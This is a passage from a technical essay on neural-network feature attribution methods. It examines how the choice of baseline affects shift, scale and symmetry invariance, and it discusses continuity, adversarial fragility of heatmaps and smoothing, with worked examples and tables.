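The remaining premise, that scores should reflect only what affects the prediction, conflicts with the use of baselines in general. Complete scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and $f(x')$ has no effect on the prediction $f(x)$. With an all-zeros baseline, the total is $f(x) - f(0)$ before the shift and

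$$f_m(x + m) - f_m(0) = f(x) - f(-m)$$

after it. In the two-feature model with $m = (-1, 0)$, these totals are 2 and 1. No set of scores can add up to both, so every complete method with an all-zeros baseline breaks shift invariance on this model, however it divides the total. A better version of the premise is that scores should reflect only the model, the input and the comparison that the user meant to make.

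A good reply to these objections is that many users never meant to make any particular comparison. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline the default in many implementations and often a pathological one. Much image software subtracts an average colour from every pixel before the network sees the picture. An all-zeros baseline then represents a uniform grey image, whereas without the subtraction it represents a black one. Two people can therefore run the same attribution code with the same default and compare their pictures with different images, without either having chosen the comparison. The 2017 experiment illustrates the risk of relying on a default baseline in this way.

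The criticism also applies more directly to gradient times input and LRP, because they have no baseline for the user to correct. A user can replace $x_i$ with $x_i - x'_i$ in gradient times input, but doing so effectively admits that the method needed a baseline.

### Proof that a moving baseline is enough

Suppose the baseline moves from $x'$ to $x' + m$ whenever the data move by $m$. For IG, the difference between input and baseline stays the same, because $m$ cancels:

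$$(x_i + m_i) - (x'_i + m_i) = x_i - x'_i.$$

Every point on the straight line moves by $m$ as well. The gradient of $f_m$ at a shifted point equals the gradient of $f$ at the original point, so

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f_m\big(x' + m + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha,$$

which is the old score.

The Shapley value with a fixed baseline uses the model's output at mixed inputs, where some features come from $x$ and the rest from $x'$. After the shift, feature $i$ of a mixed input is either $x_i + m_i$ or $x'_i + m_i$. Each new mixed input is therefore an old one plus $m$, and $f_m$ returns the old output for it, so every term in the Shapley formula and the resulting score stay the same. Both proofs work for any model, any input and any constant shift, including one that varies from feature to feature.

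This is why the IG scores in the two-feature model return to $(4/3, 2/3)$ after the shift by $(1, 0)$ once the baseline moves to $(1, 0)$. The line from there to the shifted input $(2, 1)$ runs through $(1 + \alpha, \alpha)$, where the unit computes

$$2(1 + \alpha) + \alpha - 3 = 3\alpha - 1.$$

This is the same expression as before the shift.

The shift by $(-1, 0)$ is a better test for the Shapley value because it changed the zero-baseline scores from $(3/2, 1/2)$ to $(0, 1)$. The adjusted model is now $\max(0, 2u_1 + u_2 + 1)$, the input is $(0, 1)$ and the moved baseline is $(-1, 0)$. The model returns 0 at the baseline, 1 with only the first feature set to its input value, 0 with only the second, and 2 with both. The first feature adds 1 if it is set before the second and 2 if it is set after, which averages to $3/2$. The second adds 0 or 1, which averages to $1/2$, so both scores match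 the originals.

### Which baseline rules follow the data

Given these proofs, the shift invariance of IG and the Shapley value depends on whether the baseline rule, reapplied to the shifted data, returns the old baseline plus $m$.

| Baseline rule | Follows a constant shift? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | No | The vector is the same in every encoding |
| Uniform black image | Only if the shift is equal at all pixels | One number, the smallest in the dataset, fills the whole image |
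| Blurred copy of the input | Only if the shift is equal at all pixels, apart from edge effects | Blurring the shifted image also blurs the shift |
| Mean of each feature | Yes | Adding $m_i$ to every value adds $m_i$ to the mean |
| Minimum of each feature | Yes | Adding $m_i$ to every value adds $m_i$ to the smallest |
| Training examples | Yes | They are part of the data and move with it |

A baseline set to each feature's minimum can shift with the checkerboard, unlike the uniform black image, because each pixel has its own minimum.

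The table also shows why some methods would have passed the 2017 experiment if the data had been normalised first. Subtracting each feature's mean produces the same numbers from shifted and unshifted data. An all-zeros baseline applied after that step is equivalent to using each feature's mean as the baseline in the original data.

A baseline can move with the data and still be a poor choice. Suppose the training data for the two-feature model are $(0, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$, and the task is to explain the prediction for $(1, 1)$. Taking the minimum of each feature gives the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the IG scores $(4/3, 2/3)$. Taking the mean of each feature gives the baseline $(1, 1)$, which is the input itself, so both scores are 0. Using each training example in turn as the baseline gives $(4/3, 2/3)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(-2, -1)$, which average to $(-2/9, -1/9)$. All three rules satisfy shift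 invariance, but according to the first the features raised the output, according to the second they had no effect, and according to the third they lowered it.

Choosing a baseline is also a practical problem. Sarpong and Commey cite a finding by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee that zero and mean baselines can give opposite signs for most features of the same input. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) warns that neither a zero vector nor a mean vector is always a good baseline. IG gives a score of zero to every pixel that equals the baseline, so with a black baseline, an animal's black nose would get no credit even if the network used it to recognise the animal.

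### Is it enough to state the baseline?

Sarpong and Commey consider it correct for a method to depend on the baseline. In their view, this is a failure only if researchers don't say which baseline they used or if they present their scores as the canonical ones. Their reporting checklist therefore asks for the baseline, or for the distribution it was drawn from and the number of samples.

This is right about IG, and it explains the black and white heatmaps better than calling the method unreliable does. But the checklist accepts "zero" as a description of the baseline, which the shift experiment shows is not enough. A paper could report "IG with a zero baseline" for both digit networks and satisfy the checklist item, yet readers couldn't tell that the two baselines are opposite images. A paper should state what the baseline represents, such as a black image or an applicant with no debts,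 or give the encoding along with the numbers.

Stating the baseline also doesn't show that it suits the question. Sundararajan and Najmi discuss a rejected loan applicant, who has little use for an explanation based on age because age can't be changed. They suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on every feature the applicant can't control. IG and the Shapley value then give those features a score of zero and assign the whole difference in output to features the applicant could do something about. A bank checking its model for age discrimination would instead need a baseline that differs from the applicant in age. Sundararajan and Najmi admit that choosing and interpreting a baseline takes effort, and that sometimes no choice is compelling. For those cases they offer an average over random baselines, though the distribution of baselines must then suit the question too.

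### Changing metres to centimetres

The argument for shift invariance also applies to a change of units. If a programmer converts the first feature from metres to centimetres and divides it by 100 inside the model, the same three premises hold: the predictions stay the same, the unit is arbitrary, and it has no effect on the prediction. Anyone persuaded by these premises should therefore also demand scale invariance.

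Let the new feature be $u_1 = 100x_1$ and the adjusted model $\tilde f(u_1, x_2) = f(u_1/100, x_2)$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \tilde f}{\partial u_1} = \frac{1}{100}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \qquad u_1\,\frac{\partial \tilde f}{\partial u_1} = x_1\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}.$$

The gradient for the rescaled feature shrinks by a factor of 100, but gradient times input doesn't change. In the two-feature model at $(1, 1)$, the gradient goes from $(2, 1)$ to $(0.02, 1)$, which reverses the ranking of the features, while gradient times input stays at $(2, 1)$. This is the opposite of the shift test, which the gradient passed and gradient times input failed.

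| Method | Constant shift | Change of unit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | pass | fail |
| Guided backpropagation | pass | fail |
| Gradient times input | fail | pass |
| LRP | fail | pass |
| IG or Shapley value, all-zeros baseline | fail | pass |
| IG or Shapley value, baseline moves with the data | pass | pass |
| PatternAttribution, for a linear unit | pass | pass |

The all-zeros baseline passes in the last column because zero metres is zero centimetres. PatternAttribution passes because the feature's weight shrinks by 100 while its covariance with the output grows by 100, and the method multiplies the two. SmoothGrad has an extra difficulty because noise of a fixed numerical size is physically a hundred times smaller once the feature is in centimetres. The method therefore averages over a different neighbourhood unless the user also rescales the noise.

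One can defend the gradient in the same way as zero-baseline IG. A slope of 2 per metre is the same as a slope of 0.02 per centimetre, and a user who reads the unit along with the number will not be misled. But units matter when features are ranked. If a house-price model has one feature in metres and another in years, which of them has the larger gradient depends on the units. Pixels usually share one unit, so changing the brightness scale from 0–1 to 0–255 divides every gradient by 255 and leaves the pattern of the heatmap unchanged. An experiment on images was therefore unlikely to reveal this weakness.

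### Where the requirement came from

Economists had a version of this requirement before machine learning did. In a cost-sharing problem, several customers each demand some amount of a service, $f(x)$ is the cost of supplying all of them, and a method divides the bill. A customer's share shouldn't depend on whether the company counts in litres or gallons. Sundararajan and Najmi draw on a 1999 paper by Friedman and Moulin in this field and adopt a requirement called affine scale invariance, which covers units and zero points together. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a clear statement of it in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Let $T$ replace $x_i$ with $cx_i + d$, where $c$ is not zero. Then

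$$A(f,\, x,\, x') = A(f \circ T^{-1},\; T(x),\; T(x')),$$

where $f \circ T^{-1}$ is the model that first converts the feature back. With $c = 1$ this is shift invariance, and with $d = 0$ it is scale invariance, but in both cases the baseline goes through the same conversion as the input.

The standard example is temperature, because Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both unit and zero point. Suppose a model of heating demand is $f(t) = \max(0, 18 - t)$, with $t$ in degrees Celsius, and the day is at 8 °C. With a baseline of 18 °C, the temperature's score is 10, and it is still 10 if the software converts the day's temperature to 46.4 °F and the baseline to 64.4 °F. With a baseline of zero in each scale, the score is −8 in Celsius and about −25.8 in Fahrenheit, because 0 °F is much colder than 0 °C.

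Sundararajan and Najmi need the requirement for a proof. Cost-sharing theory assumes a baseline of zero, demands that aren't negative, and a cost that never falls as demand rises. A machine-learning model need not meet any of these conditions, but one can convert the problem into one that does:

1. Shift each feature so that its baseline is zero, and reverse its direction if the input lies below the baseline. A feature that falls from 3 to 1 becomes one that rises from 0 to 2. By affine scale invariance, the scores don't change.
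2. Add a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases in any feature.
3. Find the scores for that sum and subtract the scores for the added linear function. By linearity, the result is the set of scores for the original model.

Uniqueness theorems about dividing costs then apply to attribution. One singles out IG, and another singles out the Shapley value with a fixed baseline.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that earlier work criticised this use of cost-sharing results, and they prove versions of their own. In one, IG is the only method that satisfies affine scale invariance and symmetry among those that integrate gradients along a single path on which no feature turns back. Roughly, affine scale invariance lets one stretch every feature so that it runs from 0 to 1, and the path must keep its shape under the stretching. Symmetry then makes all the features advance together,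 which leaves only the diagonal, and undoing the stretch turns the diagonal into the straight line from baseline to input. So a requirement that includes shift invariance is part of the case for IG, which satisfies shift invariance if the baseline moves with the data, even though IG with the baseline kept at zero is a well-known example of breaking it.

IG can still depend on how features are encoded, even when the baseline moves with the data. Analysts often replace an income with its logarithm, but IG follows a straight line from baseline to input, and a straight line between two incomes is not a straight line between their logarithms. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ with baseline $(1, 1)$ and input $(2, 4)$. IG gives $(2.5, 4.5)$. If both features are logarithms, the baseline becomes $(0, 0)$, the input becomes $(\ln 2, \ln 4)$, and the adjusted model is $e^{u_1 + u_2}$. IG now gives about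 $(2.33, 4.67)$. The Shapley value is $(2.5, 4.5)$ in both encodings. It stays the same under any one-to-one recoding of single features, because it uses only the model's outputs at points where each feature takes either its baseline value or its input value. If input invariance is taken in its widest sense, this is an advantage of the Shapley value over IG that the shift test can't detect.

### Symmetries of the model itself

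In all the cases so far, the programmer changes the input and then adjusts the model to match. Some models need no adjustment. A network for heart recordings may give the same diagnosis wherever in the recording the signal starts, and a network for three-dimensional shapes may give the same answer whatever the order in which a file lists the points. Crabbé and van der Schaar study such models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*. If the model treats a recording and its delayed copy alike, they argue, the scores should be the same apart from the delay. They measure this with

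$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \cos\big(A(f, P_g x),\; P_g A(f, x)\big).$$

Here $G$ is the set of symmetries, $P_g$ is the matrix that applies symmetry $g$, and the cosine is 1 when two sets of scores point in the same direction. A method whose scores always move with the input gets 1.

The gradient scores 1 if the symmetry only rearranges features. Differentiating $f(Px) = f(x)$ gives $P^\top \nabla f(Px) = \nabla f(x)$. For a rearrangement, $P^\top$ is the inverse of $P$, so $\nabla f(Px) = P\,\nabla f(x)$. The gradient is therefore rearranged in the same way as the input. If $P$ stretched a feature, $P^\top$ would not be its inverse and this step would fail, as it does when metres are changed to centimetres.

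Methods with a baseline also need the symmetry to leave the baseline unchanged. For example, the product $x_1x_2$ stays the same when the two features are swapped. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, IG gives $(1, 1)$ at both $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, as it should. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives $(1/2, 3/2)$ at $(2, 1)$, so it should give $(3/2, 1/2)$ at $(1, 2)$, but it gives $(0, 2)$ instead.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on heart recordings, molecules, three-dimensional shapes, film reviews and pictures of clothing, using exactly symmetric networks and between 433 and 1,000 test inputs per dataset. When there were too many symmetries to test them all, as with reorderings of the points in a shape, they sampled 50 at random. Two attribution methods, Feature Permutation and Gradient SHAP, scored below 1 because their baselines were random. Gradient SHAP averages gradients between the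 input and randomly chosen baselines. In one example, a network assigned exactly the same probability to a T-shirt before and after the picture was shifted, but the Gradient SHAP heatmap changed.

This seems to create a conflict over the choice of baseline. A baseline taken from the training data moves with the data under every constant shift, but a single training image changes when it is moved sideways, so it fails the symmetry condition. The mean of each pixel also fails if objects tend to sit in the middle of the frame. A uniform black image satisfies the symmetry condition, but it stays the same when a checkerboard is added to the data, so it does not follow that shift.

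The conflict disappears if the user chooses a real image, such as a black photograph, as the baseline and encodes it exactly as the software encodes the data. In the checkerboard encoding, a black photograph becomes a checkerboard, so the baseline shifts with the data. Moving a photograph sideways in that encoding means removing the checkerboard, moving the picture and adding the checkerboard back, which leaves the encoded black photograph unchanged. Only the rule "fill the baseline with the smallest number in the dataset" still causes the conflict, because it defines the baseline by the encoded numbers rather than by the photograph.

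Most image networks are only nearly symmetric, and their gradients can be less symmetric than their predictions. Crabbé and van der Schaar followed one image network through training and found that its predictions remained almost unaffected by rotations and reflections, while its gradients stopped moving with the picture. They found a similar gap in a convolutional network trained on randomly moved copies of its data. This can happen because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes. For example, adding $0.01\sin(100x)$ to a model changes its output by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by as much as 1. An attribution method built on slopes can therefore treat two pictures quite differently when the network's outputs for them are almost the same.

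## Continuity: should similar inputs receive similar explanations?

Two photographs of the same eye, taken a moment apart, differ slightly in almost every pixel. If a network gives both the same grade, a doctor would expect the high attribution scores to fall on the same lesions in both. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) turns this expectation into a requirement that nearly equivalent inputs receive nearly equivalent explanations for their predictions.

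In symbols, an attribution method is continuous for a model $f$ if

$$A(f, y) \to A(f, x) \quad \text{as} \quad y \to x$$

at every input $x$. The model stays fixed while the input moves. (A separate requirement keeps the input fixed and limits how much the scores may change when the model changes slightly.) Montavon and colleagues assume that $f$ is itself continuous. That holds for ReLU networks but not for decision trees, whose output jumps when a feature crosses a threshold.

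### How fast the scores may change

Continuity rules out jumps but allows the scores to change as steeply as they like. Lipschitz continuity is stronger. It requires a single constant $K$ such that

$$\|A(f, x) - A(f, y)\| \le K\,\|x - y\|$$

for all pairs of inputs. The gradient of $f(x) = x^{3/2}$, for example, is $\tfrac{3}{2}\sqrt{x}$. It is continuous for $x \ge 0$, but it rises so steeply near zero that no $K$ is large enough. Montavon and colleagues measure continuity by the smallest $K$ that works,

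$$\max_{x \ne y} \frac{\|A(f,x) - A(f,y)\|_1}{\|x - y\|_2},$$

where the numerator adds up the absolute changes in the scores and the denominator is the ordinary distance between the inputs. A method that jumps anywhere has an infinite value.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, point out that such ratios can be infinite for the gradient of a ReLU network, which makes them hard to estimate. They propose max-sensitivity instead, the largest change in the scores within a distance $r$ of the input:

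$$\text{SENS}_{\text{MAX}}(x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|A(f, y) - A(f, x)\|.$$

This is finite whenever the scores are bounded, and one can estimate it by sampling random points near $x$. The estimate is never too high, but it may be too low because the samples can miss the worst point.

Max-sensitivity doesn't test continuity. It can be high for a continuous method whose scores change steeply, and low for a method that jumps if the jump is more than $r$ away from the input.

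### The larger of two numbers

IG with a zero baseline jumps on the simple model $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. Let $e$ be a small positive number. For the input $(1+e, 1)$, the first feature is larger all along the straight line from zero, so the slope is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, and IG gives $(1+e, 0)$. For $(1, 1+e)$, the roles are reversed and IG gives $(0, 1+e)$. The output is $1+e$ at both inputs, but the whole score moves from one feature to the other, even as $e$ and the distance between the inputs approach zero.

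The Shapley value is continuous for this model. At $(1+e, 1)$, the first feature adds $1+e$ if it is switched on first, and $e$ if the second is already on. The second feature adds 1 if it is switched on first, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the two orders gives $(0.5+e,\; 0.5)$, and the same calculation at $(1, 1+e)$ gives $(0.5,\; 0.5+e)$. On Montavon and colleagues' measure, the Shapley value has a constant of $\sqrt 2$ for this model, while IG has an infinite one.

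Max-sensitivity depends heavily on the radius here. At $(1.05, 1)$ with $r = 0.1$, max-sensitivity is about 1.52 for IG and 0.11 for the Shapley value. With $r = 0.01$, the neighborhood is too small to reach the jump, and max-sensitivity is about 0.01 for both methods.

Montavon and colleagues used the same function to compare three methods. Sensitivity analysis, which squares the gradient, jumps where $x_1 = x_2$. So does simple Taylor decomposition, which on this function is the same as gradient times input. The third method, deep Taylor LRP, doesn't jump. In it, each unit passes its relevance only to inputs with a positive weight, in proportion to weight times value. On positive inputs their network computes the maximum as

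$$\tfrac12\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac12\max(0,\, x_2 - x_1) + \tfrac12\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2).$$

At $(1+e, 1)$ the three terms are $e/2$, $0$ and $1 + e/2$. The first goes entirely to feature 1. The last splits into $(1+e)/2$ for feature 1 and $1/2$ for feature 2. The totals are $(0.5+e,\; 0.5)$, which equal the Shapley value.

That agreement depends on how the network is built. A network can also compute the maximum of two positive numbers as $\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, x_2)$, and the same rule then gives $(e, 1)$ at the first input and $(0, 1+e)$ at the second.

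| Method | Scores at $(1+e, 1)$ | Scores at $(1, 1+e)$ | Jump? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ | yes |
| Gradient times input | $(1+e, 0)$ | $(0, 1+e)$ | yes |
| IG, zero baseline | $(1+e, 0)$ | $(0, 1+e)$ | yes |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | $(0.5+e, 0.5)$ | $(0.5, 0.5+e)$ | no |
| Deep Taylor LRP, three-unit network | $(0.5+e, 0.5)$ | $(0.5, 0.5+e)$ | no |
| Deep Taylor LRP, two-unit network | $(e, 1)$ | $(0, 1+e)$ | no |

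The last row is continuous but hard to defend, because at $(1, 1)$ it assigns the whole attribution to the second feature even though the function is symmetric in the two features. Deep Taylor LRP avoids the jump on both networks, but it violates implementation invariance, and on the second network it also violates symmetry.

The rule's continuity also depends on the units' biases never being positive. Montavon and colleagues derive the rule for such units and recommend training networks with this restriction. Without it, the rule can jump. For the unit $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 + 1)$, the rule gives the whole output to feature 1 at $(e, 0)$ and to feature 2 at $(0, e)$.

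They also tested the three methods on a network for handwritten digits by moving a "2" from left to right and adding up the scores in each quarter of the image. The network's output varied relatively little, while the scores varied strongly for the two gradient-based methods and were reasonably smooth for deep Taylor LRP. This is weak evidence because the test used only one digit, the curves have to be compared by eye, and the same researchers had helped to develop deep Taylor LRP. The scores in each quarter should also change as the digit leaves it.

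Continuity has been more useful in designing rules. Many vision networks contain max-pooling layers, which output the largest of a group of values. An early version of LRP gave all the relevance to the largest value, so its explanation jumped when a different value became the largest, as IG's does for the maximum function. Montavon and colleagues recommend sharing the relevance in proportion to the values. For the values 3 and 1, this gives 2.25 and 0.75, whereas the Shapley value gives 2.5 and 0.5. Both methods are continuous, so choosing between them requires some other reason.

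### When integrated gradients is continuous

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, prove that IG is Lipschitz continuous if the model is smooth enough. Suppose feature $i$ lies between $a_i$ and $b_i$, the partial derivative $\partial_i f$ is never larger than $M$ in absolute value, and the gradient of $f$ is itself Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$. Then the IG score of feature $i$ is Lipschitz continuous with a constant of at most

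$$M + \frac{|b_i - a_i|}{2}\,L.$$

The first term comes from the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which changes by at most the distance the input moves and multiplies an average slope of at most $M$. The second term arises because the line from baseline to input also moves. A point a fraction $t$ of the way along this line moves $t$ times as far as the input, so the gradient there changes by at most $tL$ times the distance the input moves. Averaging $t$ from 0 to 1 gives the factor of one half.

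A smooth version of the maximum shows how the bound behaves. The function

$$f_\beta(x) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\big(e^{\beta x_1} + e^{\beta x_2}\big)$$

approaches $\max(x_1, x_2)$ as $\beta$ grows. Its slopes stay below 1, so $M = 1$ is large enough, and its gradient has $L = \beta/2$. If both features lie between 0 and 2, the bound is $1 + \beta/2$. That is 6 for $\beta = 10$ and 501 for $\beta = 1000$. It has no limit, which fits the jump in the true maximum.

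For networks with ReLU or max units, Lundstrom and colleagues show only that IG may fail to be Lipschitz continuous. Their example is $|x_1 - x_2|$ with a zero baseline. At $(1, 1+e)$ the scores are $(-1,\; 1+e)$, and at $(1, 1-e)$ they are $(1,\; -1+e)$. The output is $e$ in both cases. When $e$ is small, both scores are close to 1 in size and switch sign between the two points, even though the output is close to 0. The Shapley values at these points are $(0, e)$ and $(e, 0)$.

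Not every ReLU causes a jump. The two-feature model used earlier, $\max(0, 2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, has the zero-baseline IG scores

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{2x_1 + x_2}\right)(2x_1,\; x_2)$$

when the unit is on and $(0, 0)$ when it is off. As the input approaches the point where the unit switches off, the scores shrink smoothly to zero, whereas the gradient jumps from $(2, 1)$ to $(0, 0)$. The line from baseline to input crosses the kink at a single point, and a small move of the input shifts that crossing only slightly. In the maximum, the kink runs along $x_1 = x_2$ and passes through the zero baseline. For an input on the kink, the entire line lies in it, and the slightest move puts all of the line on one side.

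Continuity can therefore depend on the baseline, just as shift invariance does. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, IG no longer jumps for the maximum function. The all-zeros baseline is the worst choice for a ReLU network without biases. The gradient of such a network is constant along every ray from zero, so IG equals gradient times input and jumps wherever that method does.

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) describes IG as always continuous. This is true for a continuous model with one feature, as in the paper's example, because completeness then makes the only score equal to $f(x) - f(x')$. With two features, IG can be discontinuous even if the model is continuous. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline is continuous for every continuous model, because it is a weighted sum of the model's outputs at inputs that combine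 features of $x$ and the baseline, and each of these outputs changes continuously with $x$.

### Experiments with nearly identical images

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for pairs of images that a person can't tell apart and that a network puts in the same class, but whose attribution scores differ widely. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small vision network, classified correctly. They tested the gradient, IG and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each unit's activity with its activity at a reference input. They limited how much each pixel value could change, and the limit was 8 or less in most of the examples (presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255).

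Their baseline was random noise that raised or lowered each pixel by the full amount. At size 8, fewer than 300 of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. By comparison, two random sets of 1,000 pixels would share only about 20 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for such networks. Ghorbani and colleagues add that random noise mostly reshuffled pixels locally and did not substantially change the overall shape of the heatmaps.

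Their deliberate attacks changed the heatmaps far more. An attack starts with the original image and takes up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the difference between the old and new scores, while keeping the total change to the image within the limit. Of the resulting images that keep the original label, it selects the one whose scores differ most from the original scores. One version lowers the scores of the pixels that scored highest at the start. Another moves the centre of the heatmap as far as possible, and a third shifts the scores towards a chosen region. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the high scores had moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

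IG was the hardest of the three methods to attack. In a smaller experiment on 100 images, the attack also worked against deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues had found to be continuous. The two findings are compatible because the experiments measure large changes over small but finite distances, which a continuous method can have.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility partly to the number of pixels. For a single unit with output $g(w^\top x)$, the gradient is $w\,g'(w^\top x)$. A change $\delta$ in the input alters each entry of it by a relative amount of about

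$$w^\top\delta \;\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}.$$

If every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, $w^\top\delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For $d$ equal weights whose squares add up to 1, that sum is $\sqrt d$, or 224 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so many invisible pixel changes can add up to a large total change.

This is only a partial explanation, however, because the relative change is the same for every pixel, so the pixels' ranking and the normalised scores used in the experiments don't change. To reorder the pixels, an attack needs at least two units with different weights, so that it can increase the influence of one relative to the other. The maximum is an extreme case of this.

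Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had studied the same problem in 2018. Yeh and colleagues associate the local Lipschitz measure with that paper, and Lundstrom and colleagues report that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola estimated it by searching nearby inputs in the data. Fokkema and colleagues list the paper among several that found counterexamples to robustness for methods such as IG, SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs on altered copies of the input).

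According to Sarpong and Commey, it was well documented by 2026 that attackers can produce arbitrary attribution maps while hardly changing the prediction. The *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, discussed earlier, measures this kind of instability in larger vision models.

### What smoothing repairs and what it costs

SmoothGrad replaces the score at $x$ with an average over noisy copies of $x$. On the maximum, suppose the noise in each feature is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gradient for feature 1 is 1 when the noisy $x_1$ is larger and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability that $x_1$ stays ahead:

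$$A_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The score now rises gradually from 0 to 1 and passes through $1/2$ where the features are equal.

The average gradient of $f$ is also the gradient of an averaged $f$, so SmoothGrad describes a smoothed version of the model. At $(1.05, 1)$ with $\sigma = 0.1$, the scores are about $(0.64, 0.36)$. Raising the second feature by 0.01 doesn't change the output, so the plain gradient of $(1, 0)$ is right for a change of that size. Raising it by 0.1 increases the output, which the plain gradient misses. The noise level determines what size of change the scores describe, so readers need to know it.

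Smoothing also breaks completeness. Averaging zero-baseline IG over noisy copies of $(1, 1)$ with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives scores that add up to about 1.06, the average of the larger of the two noisy inputs, while the model's output at $(1, 1)$ is 1.

Yeh and colleagues measured the effect of smoothing on faithfulness. Their measure, infidelity, starts from a distribution of changes $I$ to the input. It compares the change in output that the scores predict with the change that occurs:

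$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top A(f,x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

A lower value is better. They prove that the max-sensitivity of smoothed scores is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original scores around the input. They also prove that smoothing can lower infidelity. Roughly, this happens when the model is much steadier than its scores and when neighbouring scores err in opposite directions, so that averaging cancels the errors. (The bound divides by $1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$, where $C_1$ compares the unsteadiness of the model with the errors of the scores. It is therefore meaningful only for $C_1$ below $1/4$, although the theorem as printed allows values up to $1/\sqrt2$.)

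Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rows show scores multiplied by the difference between image and baseline, while the MNIST rows show scores without that factor.

| Data and method | Max-sensitivity, before and after smoothing | Infidelity, before and after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST, IG | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
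| CIFAR-10, gradient | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet, IG | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that steadiness need not come at the expense of faithfulness. That is fair for moderate smoothing of noisy scores, although smoothing improves infidelity only very slightly on ImageNet. But they also constructed scores to minimise infidelity for the removal of square patches from the image. On ImageNet, these scores were the most faithful of all the methods tested but also the least steady, with by far the lowest infidelity (0.04) and the highest max-sensitivity (1.33).

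The alternative is to smooth the model. In Yeh and colleagues' experiments, training a network on images altered to mislead it lowered both measures for gradient scores. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest limiting the network's nonlinearity during training. This fits the theorem for IG, where a smaller $L$ gives a smaller bound. Both proposals require access to training and produce a different model. If a company uses a smoothed copy of its network for explanations but makes its decisions with the original, the explanations don't describe the network that makes the decisions.

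### Should an explanation ever jump?

A rule that gives every input the same scores is continuous and has a max-sensitivity of zero. Yeh and colleagues call this explanation vacuous and use it to show that low sensitivity can't be the only goal. Shift invariance has the same weakness as continuity, because a method can satisfy either one without using the model.

A more serious objection is that the model itself may behave differently at two neighbouring inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues make this point about their own attacks, noting that the gradient at the altered input correctly measures how the output responds to small changes there. In their view, the network is fragile and the attribution method is working correctly.

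This is convincing for the gradient. Under small changes, the maximum depends only on the first feature at $(1+e, 1)$ and only on the second at $(1, 1+e)$. A continuous score would have to be wrong at one of these points. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar needs the true rate, even if a slightly different portfolio would have a different one.

It is less convincing for methods that divide up the output. IG gives the first feature $1+e$ at $(1+e, 1)$, but setting that feature to zero lowers the output only by $e$, because the second feature is almost as large. On the other side of the kink, IG makes the same error about the second feature. The Shapley value is off by 0.5 for each feature at both inputs, so its total squared error at each input is 0.5, compared with 1 for IG. Yeh and colleagues show more generally that if the scores change much more than the model's output around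 some input, their infidelity must be large at some nearby point. A jump in the scores where the output changes little is therefore a warning that they are a poor guide to the effect of larger changes in the input.

Scores that satisfy completeness cannot all be continuous where the model is discontinuous. The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so when a decision tree's output rises by 1 at a threshold, at least one of the $d$ scores must change by at least $1/d$. Making them all continuous there would require giving up completeness or explaining a smoother model than the one in use.

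### Explanations that offer a way out

Fokkema and colleagues prove that continuity also conflicts with a common practical purpose of explanations, which is to offer recourse: a change that a person rejected by a model could make to get a better decision. For some models, no attribution method can be continuous and still give useful advice to everyone who could use it, even though similar applicants should presumably get similar advice.

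The definition of useful advice has three ingredients:

- A utility $u_f(x, y)$ measures what a person with features $x$ gains by changing them to $y$. It could be the rise in a credit score, $f(y) - f(x)$. The person is satisfied if the utility is at least $\tau$.
- The person can move a distance of at most $\delta$, possibly with further constraints, such as that age can't go down.
- $T(x)$ is the set of all points $y$ that the person can reach and that would satisfy them.

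An attribution method is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever $T(x)$ is not empty,

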